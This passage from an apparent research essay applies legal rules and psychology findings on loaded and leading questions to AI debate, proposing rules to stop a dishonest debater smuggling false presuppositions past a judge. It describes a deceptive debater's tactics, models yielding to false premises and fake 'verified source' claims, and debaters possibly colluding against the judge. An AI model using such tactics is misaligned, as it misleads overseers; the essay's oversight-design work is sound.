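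Lawyers' ethics codes contain a version of this duty. *Adversary Ethics* (Underwood, 1982) quotes a rule against alluding to any matter that a lawyer "has no reasonable basis to believe is relevant to the case" or that admissible evidence will not support. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.4(e), which many states have adopted in some form, now sets nearly the same test. It covers anything a lawyer alludes to at trial, including allegations phrased as questions.

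The U.S. Supreme Court's *Michelson v. United States* (1948) shows how a judge can check a questioner's grounds. Solomon Michelson admitted paying a federal revenue agent but claimed the agent had pressed him for the money, so the verdict depended on which man the jury believed. Michelson called five witnesses to his good reputation, and the prosecutor asked four of them whether they had heard about two events in his past. One was a 1927 conviction over trademarks on watches, which Michelson had already described to the jury. The other was a 1920 arrest for receiving stolen goods, which the jury had no evidence of.

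While the jury was out of the room, the trial judge asked the prosecutor whether Michelson had in fact been arrested, according to the best information the prosecutor had. The prosecutor said yes and produced a paper record, which the defence did not challenge. The judge allowed the question and warned the jurors three times that its only purpose was to test how much the witnesses knew about Michelson's reputation. None of the witnesses seems to have heard of the arrest. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction and noted how careful the judge had been.

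This simple procedure fits a written debate well. The prosecutor had to supply a document, the other side could dispute it, and the jury saw none of this. The judge didn't have to investigate the arrest. But the document proved only that the police had arrested Michelson, while the question also implied that he had dealt in stolen goods. In the classification given earlier, this is mere insinuation, since a witness can answer "no" without conceding anything. To control it, a referee would have to ask for grounds for the implication as well as for the literal words.

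Michelson also shows that the courts' test can be looser than the ethics codes suggest. The judge told the jurors that the rules of evidence left no lawful way to prove the arrest. A rule that requires admissible evidence to support a question would, read literally, have forbidden this one. The evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, in a passage that the Supreme Court reproduced, objected that lawyers often ask such questions for their "covert insinuation" and don't care if the witness says no. He wanted judges to forbid such questions unless the lawyer asked them in good faith.

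Courts sometimes require little support for a question. In *United States v. Giddins*, a federal appeals court accepted evidence of the prosecutor's good faith that included a newspaper story about the relationship he had asked about. The question alone might have suggested a partnership in crime, but the court thought the surrounding questions and answers dispelled that suggestion. A newspaper story would be weak support for a technical claim in an AI debate, because a dishonest debater with internet access could find a page supporting almost anything.

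### How often courts enforce the duty

Appeals sometimes succeed. In *United States v. Brown* (1975), a federal appeals court reversed a conviction after a prosecutor had put suggestive questions to a witness named Centers, who denied what they suggested. The evidence was close on whether Brown had helped Centers escape or had only used a route that others had created. The trial judge had told jurors to disregard the denials, but had neither struck nor condemned the questions. In *United States v. Ramon Rivera*, another appeals court accepted that even an unanswered question might justify a reversal if it was insinuating enough and the judge's correction was equivocal.

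These cases don't show how often lawyers ask questions without grounds, because most such questions would never reach an appeal court. The other side first has to notice the problem. In California, the defence normally can't complain about a prosecutor's misconduct on appeal unless it objected at the trial and asked the judge to admonish the jury (*People v. Mayfield*, 1997). The trial judge then has wide discretion. The Supreme Court in *Michelson* expected appeal courts to overturn rulings on this kind of questioning only rarely, since the considerations are hard to judge from a written record. Even a proven error may not be enough to overturn a verdict. For misconduct under California law, the court in the 2019 appeal required a reasonable probability that the error had contributed to the verdict.

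Underwood reports a general view that dirty tricks benefit the lawyers who use them because the injured party has no meaningful remedy. A lawyer who wins a verdict by trickery can use it to press for a better settlement while an appeal is pending, and the appeal may never be heard. An opponent can ask for a mistrial, but that may waste a year's wait for a court date. This view comes from trial lawyers and academics writing more than forty years ago, and is based on experience rather than data. The incentives they describe haven't obviously changed.

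Judges seemed much more willing to punish deception in written submissions. Underwood describes a New York judge who discovered that a lawyer had left an earlier adverse ruling out of his papers, and who threatened contempt proceedings against any lawyer who did the same in future. Anyone can detect that kind of omission by comparing the papers with the court file, but proving that a lawyer had no grounds for a question requires finding out what the lawyer knew. An AI debate is entirely written, so its designers could make more of the misconduct detectable by checking documents.

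They could also choose the penalty. Suppose a questioner gains g if an improper question gets through and loses f if the referee catches it, which happens with probability p. Asking the question benefits the questioner on average when (1 − p)g > pf, or p < g/(g + f). If the questioner only has to rephrase, f is close to zero and asking is nearly always worthwhile. If the penalty is three times the gain, the referee needs to catch just over a quarter of improper questions to make them not worth asking. Training would push a debater towards whichever policy scored better. But with a heavy penalty, an honest debater might stop asking difficult questions if the referee makes mistakes.

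### Other legal systems

England and Wales put more of the burden on the lawyer. The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers there, forbids them to make a serious allegation against anyone without reasonable grounds, or to ask questions merely to insult, humiliate or annoy. A barrister who had the chance to cross-examine a witness also can't make a serious allegation against that witness later without having raised it in cross-examination. This second duty would be useful in an AI debate, because a rule against loaded questions wouldn't prevent a debater from saving an accusation for its final statement, when its opponent could no longer answer.

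English criminal courts also hold ground rules hearings before children and other vulnerable witnesses testify. The judge hears from the lawyers, often with advice from a communication specialist called an intermediary, and can then set the length and manner of the questioning and, if necessary, decide which questions the lawyers may ask. In R v Lubemba (2014), the Court of Appeal thought it entirely reasonable for a judge to invite defence lawyers to put their questions in writing beforehand. The hearings are mainly meant to help the witness understand the questions and to prevent distress. They are also the closest ordinary courts come to having a referee read every question first, and they show that cross-examination is still possible under that kind of review.

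In Australia, section 41 of the Evidence Act 1995 limits the judge's discretion. The court must disallow a question in cross-examination, or tell the witness they need not answer it, if it considers the question misleading or confusing, unduly harassing or repetitive, or based only on a stereotype. A question isn't improper merely because it challenges the witness's truthfulness. The court has this duty even if nobody objects. That is the part most worth borrowing for AI debate, because an honest debater that overlooks a presupposition won't object to it, and the debate judge needs protection most in those cases.

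In German criminal trials, the presiding judge questions witnesses first, then lets the other judges, the prosecution and the defence ask questions. Under section 241 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, the presiding judge may reject a question that is unsuitable or irrelevant. If a question's admissibility is in doubt, the whole court decides under section 242. Because the judge does so much of the questioning, the lawyers have less opportunity to build a story through their questions. But the judges who screen the questions also decide the verdict, in many cases with lay judges, so they have already heard any question they reject.

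The same is true of American trials without a jury, where the judge who rules on objections also decides the facts. In Mississippi's chancery courts, for example, the objection to assumed facts is a matter of feel, according to Better Chancery, and the judge may overrule it and then disregard the answer. An AI debate would work the same way if a single model both screened the questions and picked the winner. It would cost less to run than a debate with a separate referee, but it would depend on the model's ability to ignore what it had read.

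### Two rules for an AI debate

The court rules suggest two rules for debaters who question each other. Both are proposals.

The first, which could be called the record rule, is that a question may assume only what is in the record or what the other debater has conceded. The law separates lawyers, whose statements aren't evidence, from witnesses, whose testimony is, but a debater acts as both. The rule should therefore add that a debater's assertion establishes only that the debater made it. Otherwise, the dishonest debater could write "The level rises" in its opening statement and then ask how much of the rise comes from the bubble. A question could refer to a disputed claim by saying whose it is, as in "On your account, how much does the level rise?", but could not treat the claim as settled.

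The second is the lodged-grounds rule. If a debater wants a question to assume anything further, it must list each assumption with its grounds and lodge the list with the referee before the debate judge sees the question. For example, a debater that wants to ask "How much does the salt in the glass raise the level?" must list the claim that the glass holds salt water and quote a source for it. If the puzzle mentions only water, the referee refuses the question or has the debater ask it as an open hypothetical. If an overlooked line of the puzzle mentions seawater, the referee allows the question, and the debate judge learns a fact that changes the answer.

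As in Michelson, the list should be kept from the debate judge, since a page of unproved claims would do the same damage as a loaded question. The opposing debater should see it and have a chance to challenge it. This need not spoil the surprise that cross-examiners often depend on, because in the procedure of Barnes and colleagues, a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate answers the questions. The current opponent could inspect the list while the copy answered without having seen it.

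Lodging grounds would also help when the dishonest debater blocks good questions by disputing everything they presuppose. If that debater denied that floating ice displaces any water, the honest debater could lodge a physics textbook's statement that it does, then ask the question. Similarly, Rule 201 lets American judges accept a fact without proof if it is generally known locally, or if they can readily confirm it from a source whose accuracy nobody can reasonably question. Each side may ask to be heard on the matter. A referee could keep a collection of standard references for this purpose.

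How much the referee could verify would depend on the kind of ground that the debater offered.

| Ground | What the referee can check | What may be beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation from the debate | Whether the words are in the transcript | Whether a paraphrase of them is fair |
| Earlier concession | Whether the other debater made it and has not withdrawn it | Whether the conceded claim is true |
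| Calculation | The arithmetic | Whether the starting figures are right |
| Passage from an outside source | Whether the passage exists, if the referee has the source | Whether the source is right |
| The debater's own expertise | Almost nothing | The whole claim |

Even a model that made these checks perfectly would let some false presuppositions through. The prosecutor's paper record in Michelson satisfied the judge because police records are hard to invent and the defence would have known if this one was wrong. In a debate about an unfamiliar branch of chemistry, a debater could quote a real paper that is mistaken, and the referee would have no reason to refuse the question. The referee also can't tell whether a model believes what it has lodged. Courts can't tell what a lawyer believes either, which is why the judge in Michelson asked for a document.

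The last row of the table is the most awkward, because AI debate is meant for subjects that the debaters understand better than anyone checking them. An honest debater may know that a reaction releases heat but have no source to quote. The referee should then refuse to let its question assume this, but the debater can still assert it in its next statement and give its reasons. The debate judge then sees the claim in a form that the opponent can attack directly.

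## Leading questions and their effect on the one who answers

A leading question, such as "The car was speeding, wasn't it?", can satisfy the record rule and still push whoever answers it towards one reply. American courts restrict leading questions mainly when lawyers question their own witnesses.

### Who may lead a witness

Under Rule 611(c) of the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence, as it stood in December 2024, a lawyer should not ask leading questions on direct examination except as necessary to develop the witness's testimony. The judge should ordinarily allow them on cross-examination and when a lawyer calls a hostile witness, the opposing party, or a witness identified with that party, such as its employee.

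People who testify for a party often want to help it. If that party's lawyer asks, "The light was red, wasn't it?", a friendly witness only has to agree, and the jury hears the lawyer's account instead of the witness's own. A witness for the other side has a reason to look for the flaw in the question. According to vLex's *§ 20.03 LEADING QUESTIONS*, the law assumes that a witness under cross-examination is less open to suggestion.

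The drafting committee's notes, reproduced in Justia's *Rule 611* (2010), list several traditional exceptions that the committee kept. Lawyers may lead their own witness if the witness is hostile, unwilling or biased, can recall nothing more, is a child, or is an adult who has trouble communicating. They may also lead on undisputed preliminary matters. The exception for children fits the reasoning behind the rule badly, because a child who has fallen silent may need prompting but may also be especially likely to accept whatever the lawyer suggests.

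The committee included the word "ordinarily" to deal with cross-examination "in form only", where the witness and the questioner want the same result. Suppose a patient who is suing a doctor calls the doctor as a witness. The doctor's own lawyer then gets to cross-examine, but the doctor has every reason to agree with that lawyer, so the judge should refuse leading questions.

Judges have to estimate this for each witness, and the committee noted that appeal courts almost never reverse a verdict because of leading questions. According to the State Bar of Michigan, a reversal requires a clear abuse of discretion that caused substantial prejudice. The New York State Bar Association complains that trial judges also err the other way, by refusing to let lawyers lead witnesses who really are adverse, and that appeal courts let those rulings stand.

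So the rule depends on the prediction that friendly witnesses will follow suggestions and hostile ones will resist them. Psychologists have tested the first part of this prediction much more than the second.

### Smashed, hit and the barn

In the best-known experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car crashes, had them write an account of each, and asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into", "collided with", "bumped into", "hit" or "contacted" each other. Simply Psychology's *Loftus and Palmer (1974)* reports that the average estimate was 40.8 miles per hour for "smashed", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted". These questions are leading but not loaded, at least about speed. They presuppose that the cars touched, which was true, and the verb only suggests how hard.

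Someone who couldn't decide between 30 and 40 may have chosen the number that fit the question, without remembering the crash any differently. Loftus and Palmer therefore ran a second experiment with three groups of 50. The speed question used "smashed" for one group and "hit" for another, while the third, a control group, wasn't asked about speed. A week later, everyone was asked whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but 32% of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 14% of the "hit" group and 12% of the control group, according to tutor2u's study notes.

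Loftus recently told the psychologist Rolf Zwaan that the participants may have heard glass breaking, as Zwaan recounts in *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope*. If so, those who reported glass may have combined a real sound with what the question implied, and textbooks exaggerate when they say that one verb created the memory.

Loftus (1975) tested whether a false presupposition in a question could affect what people later reported seeing. Loftus showed 150 students a film of a car accident, then asked half of them how fast a white sports car was going when it passed the barn on a country road. The others got the same question without the barn. The film showed no barn. A week later, about 17% of the first group reported having seen one, against about 3% of the second. The barn question is loaded in the sense used here, since giving any speed accepts that there was a barn. Loftus argued that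 questions asked soon after an event may distort a witness's memory of it. Most of the students who answered the barn question, however, did not later report a barn.

### What happened when others repeated the experiments

The verb effect has often failed to replicate. Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024), in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, showed 1,204 people online a nine-second video of a crash. Their first two studies found no reliable difference between using "smashed" and "hit" in the speed question, so they tried "smashed" against "contacted", the pair that ought to differ most, and again found none. They list three earlier failures, from 1978, 1988 and 2021, and other studies in which the effect appeared only in some settings or age groups. FORRT's *Reconstruction of automobile destruction*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records another failure,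 from a 2017 study that used a collision in sport instead of a car crash.

Holmes and colleagues suspected that earlier replications had failed because they did not ask participants to describe the crash in writing. Adding this step made no overall difference. But participants who wrote longer descriptions were less likely to be swayed by the verb, and the pattern appeared again in the final study. The finding came from exploratory analyses, so it deserves some caution, though it makes sense that people with a detailed account of their own would rely less on the questioner's.

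The broader finding, that false information supplied after an event can change what people report about it, is much better supported. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, repeated a 1978 experiment by Loftus and others, using a crash staged in the video game *Grand Theft Auto*. Participants later read statements from supposed fellow witnesses, some of which named the wrong traffic sign. Misled participants picked the correct sign less often than controls. The effect was smaller but still present when participants bet points on their answers, which gave them a reason to report what they remembered. Part of the original effect therefore probably came from people giving the answer they thought the experimenters wanted.

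This supports the barn result only indirectly, because the false sign appeared in a statement rather than a question. In *Research as it Happens*, a podcast about a larger test of the verb effect, Zwaan describes 71 laboratories preparing to repeat the 1974 experiment, but has reported no results as of October 2026.

These participants had no reason to resist the questioner, so they resemble neutral witnesses. The evidence therefore gives some support to the ban on leading one's own witness, especially when the question also includes a false detail. It can't show that leading questions are safe to use on a hostile witness.

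### Children under cross-examination

In a 2003 study, psychologists Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne interviewed five- and six-year-olds about a visit to a police station, and later questioned the same children in the style of a defence lawyer. Most of the children changed at least one earlier answer, and they changed true answers as well as false ones.

Rule 611(c) would ordinarily have allowed the leading questions in that second interview, because the questioner was playing the opposing lawyer. But children don't gain the confidence or skill to contradict an adult just because the adult is on the other side. The experiment shows that a witness needs the ability to resist leading questions as well as a motive, while the rule depends only on motive. It provides little evidence about adults, who may resist much better.

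### How language models answer

A language model that answers questions in a debate can accept a false claim in a question and build on it, even though it has no memory of a crash to distort and can reread the transcript as often as its operators allow.

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, measured how often this happens. They collected about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, some true and some false, and put each to the models in five wordings. One false claim is that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile. The neutral wording asks the model to verify it. A mild version mentions that the user has heard it, and a stronger one calls it widely accepted and asks for further evidence. The fourth asks for an article confirming the claim, and the fifth demands a report confirming it.

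Another model then judged whether each response agreed with the claim, disagreed or stayed neutral. Its labels matched those of human annotators well, with an F1 score of 0.93 out of 1 (F1 combines the share of cases a judge catches with the share of its labels that are right). On a false claim, only disagreement counted as accurate, so the failures include some neutral responses.

The table gives the percentage of false claims each model challenged. "Reasoning" means the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The last three columns show results with reasoning switched on.

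| Model | All wordings, little or no reasoning | All wordings, with reasoning | Neutral question | "Widely accepted" | Demand for a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1 | 58.1 | 78.8 | 63.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7 | 67.2 | 80.0 | 69.5 | 55.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.7 | 66.3 | 78.9 | 67.9 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3 | 68.3 | 79.2 | 66.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6 | 73.2 | 84.7 | 74.5 | 60.7 |
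| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6 | 73.7 | 84.0 | 76.4 | 58.8 |

Calling a false claim widely accepted lowered the models' scores by between about 8 points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 15 points (GPT-OSS 20B) compared with the neutral question. Demanding a report usually lowered scores far more, but that wording both presupposes a falsehood and orders the model to argue for it. A debater's loaded question contains no such order, so the "widely accepted" column is probably the better guide to debate.

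Stronger wording also raised agreement with true claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning agreed with 80.3% of them after a neutral question and 91.4% after a demand for a report. So the models were leaning towards whatever the user had presupposed, true or false, and not just becoming confused.

Reasoning improved scores modestly, by 2 to 13 points on false claims and 2 to 11 points on all claims, depending on the model. In five of the six models, it helped more with the demands than with the neutral questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, rose from 45.3% to 58.8% on demands but only from 82.9% to 84.0% on neutral questions. Sathyanathan and colleagues ran the Gemini and GPT-5 Mini tests in December 2025 and January 2026. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may well score higher.

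Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model supported the claim despite expressing uncertainty in its reasoning. In 43%, the model picked out favourable facts, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented something. About 12% included invented evidence, nearly always after the user had asked for an article or report.

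Training can make models somewhat more resistant to false premises. In *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) took true descriptions of pictures, replaced a detail with a false one, and generated questions that assumed the false detail. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads both images and text, to examine the premise before answering. Its main score for recognizing false premises rose from 75.9 to 79.5. A model that rejected every premise would catch all the false ones, so it also matters how often the model was right when it accepted a premise. That rose from 70.9% to 74.9%, which means about a quarter of the premises it accepted were still false.

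### Pleasing a user and trusting a source

Agreeing with false claims often looks like an attempt to please the user, a habit that researchers call sycophancy. Training a debater to beat its questioner might remove this habit. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) identifies a second cause of agreement that such training might leave in place.

In one experiment, eight models answered trivia questions that came with a note endorsing a wrong answer. One version of the note attributed the answer to "the verified source". In another, the user claimed to be a domain expert and to be pretty sure of the answer. The source note overturned between 45% and 88% of previously correct answers in seven of the models. The user's claim had a smaller effect on most of the models, though OLMo-2 responded about equally to both notes and Gemini-3.1-Pro wasn't swayed by either.

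More authoritative wording had more effect. In the five open-weight models, a note with a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and one citing a "verified source" changed the most, even though both named the same wrong answer and neither contained any evidence.

Kumar and Chopra also identified one pattern of activity inside the models that went with endorsement by a source and another that went with endorsement by a user, and removed each in turn. In Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern cut agreement with a wrong source by about 70 percentage points and agreement with a wrong user by about 17. Removing the user pattern cut them by about 11 and 42 points, respectively. The separation was less clear in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source pattern reduced agreement with the user about as much as removing the user pattern did. Still, a developer who has trained a model not to flatter its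 users can't assume that it will also question a claim labelled as verified.

A dishonest debater could exploit this by asking, "Given the verified finding that the level rises, how much of the rise comes from the bubble?" Under the lodged-grounds rule, the referee would ask for the finding and refuse the question if there was none. Another proposal would have the referee remove words such as "verified" and "established" even from questions it allows. In the cross-examination that Barnes and colleagues designed, the copy that answers might see only the question, so it could not tell whether such words were justified.

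Repetition can also put pressure on the one who answers. Kumar and Chopra used a test called SYCON, in which a user keeps asserting a false premise over several turns. They tested five open-weight models before altering anything inside them. When these models rejected the premise at first, they later gave in between 25% and 58% of the time. The samples were fairly small, but the rates support one feature of the procedure of Barnes and colleagues, which lets a questioner who tries again get a fresh copy of the answerer that hasn't faced the earlier attempts. However, this also lets the questioner keep trying until one copy makes a mistake.

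### Does wanting to win help?

All of these models were answering as assistants. Sathyanathan and colleagues suggest that an assistant may treat agreement as what the user wants. A debater, by contrast, gains nothing by pleasing its opponent and could lose the debate by accepting a false presupposition. Lawyers are allowed to lead hostile witnesses for the same reason, and training to win would plausibly remove much of the tendency to agree.

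But neither study tested its questions on a model acting as a debater, and some failures would probably remain in that role. Even with neutral questions, the reasoning models in the table failed to challenge 15% to 21% of false claims. Some of those failures presumably came from missing knowledge. If a model has no information that the Sphinx is west of the Nile, trying to win a debate won't supply it. Models may also still defer to a supposedly verified source, since that deference seems partly separate from the tendency to please.

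Both debaters also have a motive to resist the claims in their opponent's questions. An honest debater that resists every such claim will usually be resisting falsehoods, but a dishonest debater that does the same will resist true claims. Sathyanathan and colleagues' models already selected and misrepresented facts to support a user's false claim. A debater whose reward depends on defending a wrong answer has more reason to do so.

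Researchers could test this fairly easily by choosing claims that a model judges correctly when the question is neutral, then putting loaded versions of the questions to the same model as an assistant and as a debater trained to win. Half of the presuppositions should be true. Suppose the assistant rejects 75% of the false presuppositions and 10% of the true ones, while the debater rejects 95% of the false ones and 40% of the true ones. The debater would look much harder to fool, mostly because it had learned to disagree whether or not the presupposition was true. A second version of each question could attribute the presupposition to a verified source, to test whether training to win also protects the model against false presuppositions that carry this attribution.

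### Proposed rules for answering

The rules in this part are proposals for AI debate, and nobody appears to have tested them in one.

A debater should be free to ask its opponent leading questions, because they help an honest debater get a clear answer from an evasive opponent. Asked "The floating cube displaces its own weight of water, doesn't it?", the opponent has to accept the claim or defend a denial. An open question such as "What do you think about displacement?" would let it avoid the claim. The record rule still applies, so a debater may not ask "The extra water spills over, doesn't it?"

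A debater should not lead its own side or a neutral helper, meaning a model or person with no stake in the result, such as one that looks up facts or checks calculations for both debaters. A copy of the debater, rewarded for the same victory, would have a strong reason to agree with it, so its "yes" would add nothing. A neutral helper is more useful but also more at risk of being led, because it will probably be an ordinary assistant like the models that Sathyanathan and colleagues tested. The debater should have to ask it, "Does the level rise, fall or stay the same?" rather than "The level rises, doesn't it?" Courts' exception for undisputed preliminaries could carry over, so that a debater could still use a leading question to establish quickly that the ice floats.

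As with the doctor and the doctor's lawyer, the referee should consider the participants' interests and ignore their titles. If a supposedly neutral helper is a copy of the debater questioning it, the ban on leading one's own side should apply. If two debaters had learned to cooperate against the judge, their questioning would also be cross-examination in form only, but a referee might find their cooperation very hard to detect.

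Finally, a reply that corrects the question's premise should always count as an answer, so that nobody can hold a debater to yes or no. Under this rule, Alexinus could not have insisted on a yes or no to his question about the beatings. A debater asked how much of the rise comes from the bubble could reply, "The level doesn't rise," and the debate judge's instructions would explain that this answers the question. A questioner that quoted the exchange would have to include the correction.

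The debaters' instructions should mention this right explicitly. Li and colleagues note that models' success with false premises in earlier benchmarks depended heavily on whether they had explicit guidance. It might also help to have the debater list a question's assumptions before answering. Many of the failures that Sathyanathan and colleagues read contained doubts that were missing from the final response, and a list would give the model a place to act on them. The finding about longer descriptions in Holmes and colleagues' crash studies offers very tentative support for this approach, since a debater that has already written its own account of the melting ice may be harder to lead away from it.

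The right to give a corrective answer needs a limit, because a dishonest debater could abuse it to avoid good questions, and a complete protocol has to discourage that. At a minimum, a corrective answer should name the claim it rejects. "The level doesn't rise" would meet this standard, unlike "The claim is framed in the wrong way", because it gives the opponent a definite statement to attack and the debate judge something to check against the weight of the ice.

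## Whether a denial or an objection undoes a loaded question

A debater can give a corrective answer, saying that a question's presupposition is false, but the debate judge has already read the question by then. Psychologists have found that a question can shift what people believe even when the person answering denies what it implies, which they call the innuendo effect. In court, a lawyer can object instead of leaving the witness to deny the claim, but jurors may then wonder what the lawyer wants to hide.

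### Why people treat questions as evidence

In 1981, Daniel Wegner and three colleagues studied incriminating news headlines, some phrased as questions and some as denials. *Where Leading Questions Can Lead* (Swann, Giuliano and Wegner, 1982) sums up the result with an invented example. People tend to infer that Maxwell is guilty from "Did Maxwell strike his teacher?" and also from "Maxwell did not strike his teacher". Presumably the denial has this effect because people rarely deny an accusation that nobody has made.

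Swann and colleagues wanted to know why questions have this effect. They recorded interviews in which a student asked a female student either six questions meant to draw out signs of an outgoing personality, such as how she would liven up a party, or six meant to draw out signs of shyness. Then 155 men heard only the questions, only the answers, both or neither, and rated the woman on a seven-point scale from shy to outgoing. Men who heard only the questions gave an average rating of 4.98 after the outgoing set and 3.77 after the shy set, compared with 4.40 from men who heard nothing. The same women had answered both sets, so their personalities can't explain the difference.

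The men who heard only the questions could tell that the questions were biased, but were still influenced by them. The more biased they thought the questions were, the more extreme their ratings tended to be (a correlation of 0.41). They seem to have reasoned that an interviewer who asks such pointed questions must already know something about the person.

A second experiment, with 198 men, tested this explanation. The researchers told half of the men that the interviewer had never met the woman and had drawn the questions at random from a fishbowl. In this group, men who heard only the questions rated her at about 4.1 whichever set they heard, so the questions alone no longer had an effect. Men who also heard her answers still rated her at 4.76 after the outgoing questions and 3.81 after the shy ones. She had answered by describing her livelier or shyer moments, and the men counted this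 as evidence even though they knew the topics had been chosen at random. In an AI debate, a careless direct answer could likewise do harm that a warning about the questioner would not undo.

A debate judge can't assume that a debater picks its questions at random. Knowing that one of the debaters may be dishonest probably isn't enough to cancel the effect of a loaded question. Kapferer reports that innuendo persuades people less than a direct accusation does, but still leaves a bad impression of its target when the source has little credibility. The research Kapferer summarizes may include the headline experiments. A dishonest debater may still ask a question because it knows something damaging, whereas a question picked at random can't be based on such knowledge.

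This creates a problem for the lodged-grounds rule, under which a debater must give the referee its grounds for anything a question assumes beyond the record. If the debate judge knows about the rule, every question the referee allows has an implied endorsement. One proposal is to instruct the debate judge that the referee's approval is not evidence for what a question implies. It is uncertain whether people or models would follow that instruction, since noticing the bias helped the men so little.

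### Denials on the witness stand

In a 1990 mock-jury experiment, 105 participants read about a rape trial in which a lawyer used a question during cross-examination to hint that either the victim or an expert witness had a bad reputation. Depending on the version, the witness denied it, the witness admitted it, or the witness's lawyer objected. The question didn't affect how credible participants found the victim, but it significantly lowered the expert's credibility, even when the expert denied the implication or the judge sustained the objection.

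One possible reason for the split is that readers could judge the victim by her own account, while people have to take an expert's training and standing on trust. A hint about the expert's reputation undermines that trust. Readers may also have thought it unfair to attack the victim.

The split may also be partly chance. Two witnesses and three responses make six combinations, so the groups can't have averaged more than about 17 people. Comparing two groups that small gives about a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference only if it is close to a full standard deviation, which is a large effect in psychology. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on the victim's credibility, so it is weak evidence that a denial protects any kind of witness.

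An AI debater resembles the expert more than the victim, because debate is meant for subjects that the debate judge can't assess alone. But an honest debater can rely less on its reputation by giving reasons that the judge can check, such as the sum for the ice cube.

These experiments are limited as evidence about debate because they all concern people's character or actions, and none tests a technical claim such as a rise in the water level. The cross-examiner's question was also an insinuation, which the witness could deny with a plain "no". A loaded question in a debate might have a stronger effect because a presupposition is harder to deny, or a weaker one if people care less about water levels than about scandal.

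### What to put in a denial

Nyhan and Reifler (2021) found that after people read innuendo about a politician, a different explanation of what had happened corrected their beliefs better than a denial did, even when the denial had good support. Participants read news dispatches about Don Swensen, a fictional Alaska state senator, and the researchers varied the number and content of the dispatches between groups. They made sure the groups held similar views about how corrupt the people running the government were, since cynical readers might believe a hint of misconduct more easily.

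This seems to be because a bare denial doesn't explain why something happened, which leaves the hint as the best explanation readers have. Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation* describes a study consistent with this. When a news story leaves people to infer what happened, they may infer something false, and that belief is harder to correct than an error the story states outright. So an implied claim may persuade fewer people at first, as Kapferer reports, but be harder to correct in those it does persuade.

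An honest debater should therefore deny that the water rises and explain what does happen to it. The 200 characters that Barnes and colleagues allowed for an answer might not be enough to do this for a question about an unfamiliar branch of chemistry.

### The duty to object in time

The opposing lawyer can try to stop a loaded question by objecting before the witness answers. Rule 103(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence gives the lawyer a strong reason to do so promptly. A party can claim on appeal that the judge wrongly admitted evidence only if it objected or moved to strike (asked the judge to remove the testimony from the record) in time, and gave a specific ground unless the ground was obvious. The error must also have affected a substantial right. The drafting committee explained in its notes that an objection alerts the judge and lets the lawyer who asked the question correct the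 problem. An appeal court may notice a plain error that nobody objected to, but it doesn't have to.

Silence can be costly in an AI debate too, since the rules of Barnes and colleagues favour claims that go unchallenged.

But objecting may also harm the lawyer's case. A trial manual cited in *Beyond Instructions to Disregard* (Wilson, Spellman and York, 2014) advises lawyers to object sparingly, because jurors may react badly and the judge may not agree. An objection interrupts the trial at the damaging moment and shows the jury which testimony the lawyer is afraid of.

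### Two experiments on objections

Earlier experiments couldn't show whether objections backfire, because mock jurors who heard improper testimony also always heard an objection to it. Wilson and colleagues varied the objection separately from the testimony. Their report is a working paper, which they submitted to a journal in 2005 or 2006 and posted in 2014.

In the first experiment, 225 students followed the trial of a man accused of arranging the murder of a pregnant former lover. He had denied having any contact with her for months, but under cross-examination he blurted out that he had tried to warn her. The admission was especially damaging because a criminologist had testified that people who commit this kind of crime usually threaten the victim first. One group never heard the admission, and another heard it without interruption. For the other three groups, the videotape cut to 30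 seconds of static straight after it. The experimenter told one of these groups only that part of the tape had been erased. She told the other two that the defence lawyer had objected because the police had not read the man his rights. In one group, she said the judge had overruled the objection. In the other, she said the judge had sustained it and told the jury to disregard the admission.

The second experiment had 309 usable participants and used a different case, from the television series *Law & Order*. A prosecutor asked a man whether he had supplied his wife with cocaine before the violent outburst in which their daughter died. This time the defence lawyer objected on screen, between the question and the answer. The judge overruled the objection and the man gave a vague reply. The meaningless interruption lasted only 10 seconds.

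| What the mock jurors heard | Guilty verdicts, experiment 1 | Certainty of guilt (1 to 9), experiment 1 | Guilty verdicts, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damaging testimony | 16% | 3.6 | Not tested |
| Testimony, no interruption | 42% | 5.2 | 55% |
| Testimony, objection overruled | 51% | 5.5 | 63% |
| Testimony, objection sustained with an instruction to disregard | 22% | 4.5 | Not tested |
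| Testimony, meaningless interruption | 24% | 4.3 | 49% |

In both experiments, guilty verdicts were more common after an overruled objection than after no objection, but neither difference was statistically significant. The first experiment had 45 people in each group, so the rise from 42% to 51% amounts to four extra guilty verdicts. A rough pooling of the two experiments gives an increase of about 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 19. That range includes both no effect and an increase large enough to worry a defence lawyer.

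In both experiments, the significant difference was between an overruled objection and a meaningless interruption. Wilson and colleagues argue that an objection is also an interruption, so it should distract jurors in the same way. Since the objection didn't lower the number of guilty verdicts, they reason that something else about it must have made the testimony count for more. They think it signalled that the defence feared the testimony.

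This is plausible, but a screen full of static is much stranger than a lawyer standing up to speak and may distract people more. When participants in the second experiment named the witness who had influenced them most, 22% of those who saw the static named the defendant, compared with 37% after the objection and 39% after no interruption. If the objection had drawn attention to his testimony, more people should have named him after it than after no interruption. The paper acknowledges that its design also can't separate the effect of an objection from the effect of the ruling on it. Some participants may have taken the judge's decision to overrule the objection as a sign that the testimony was sound.

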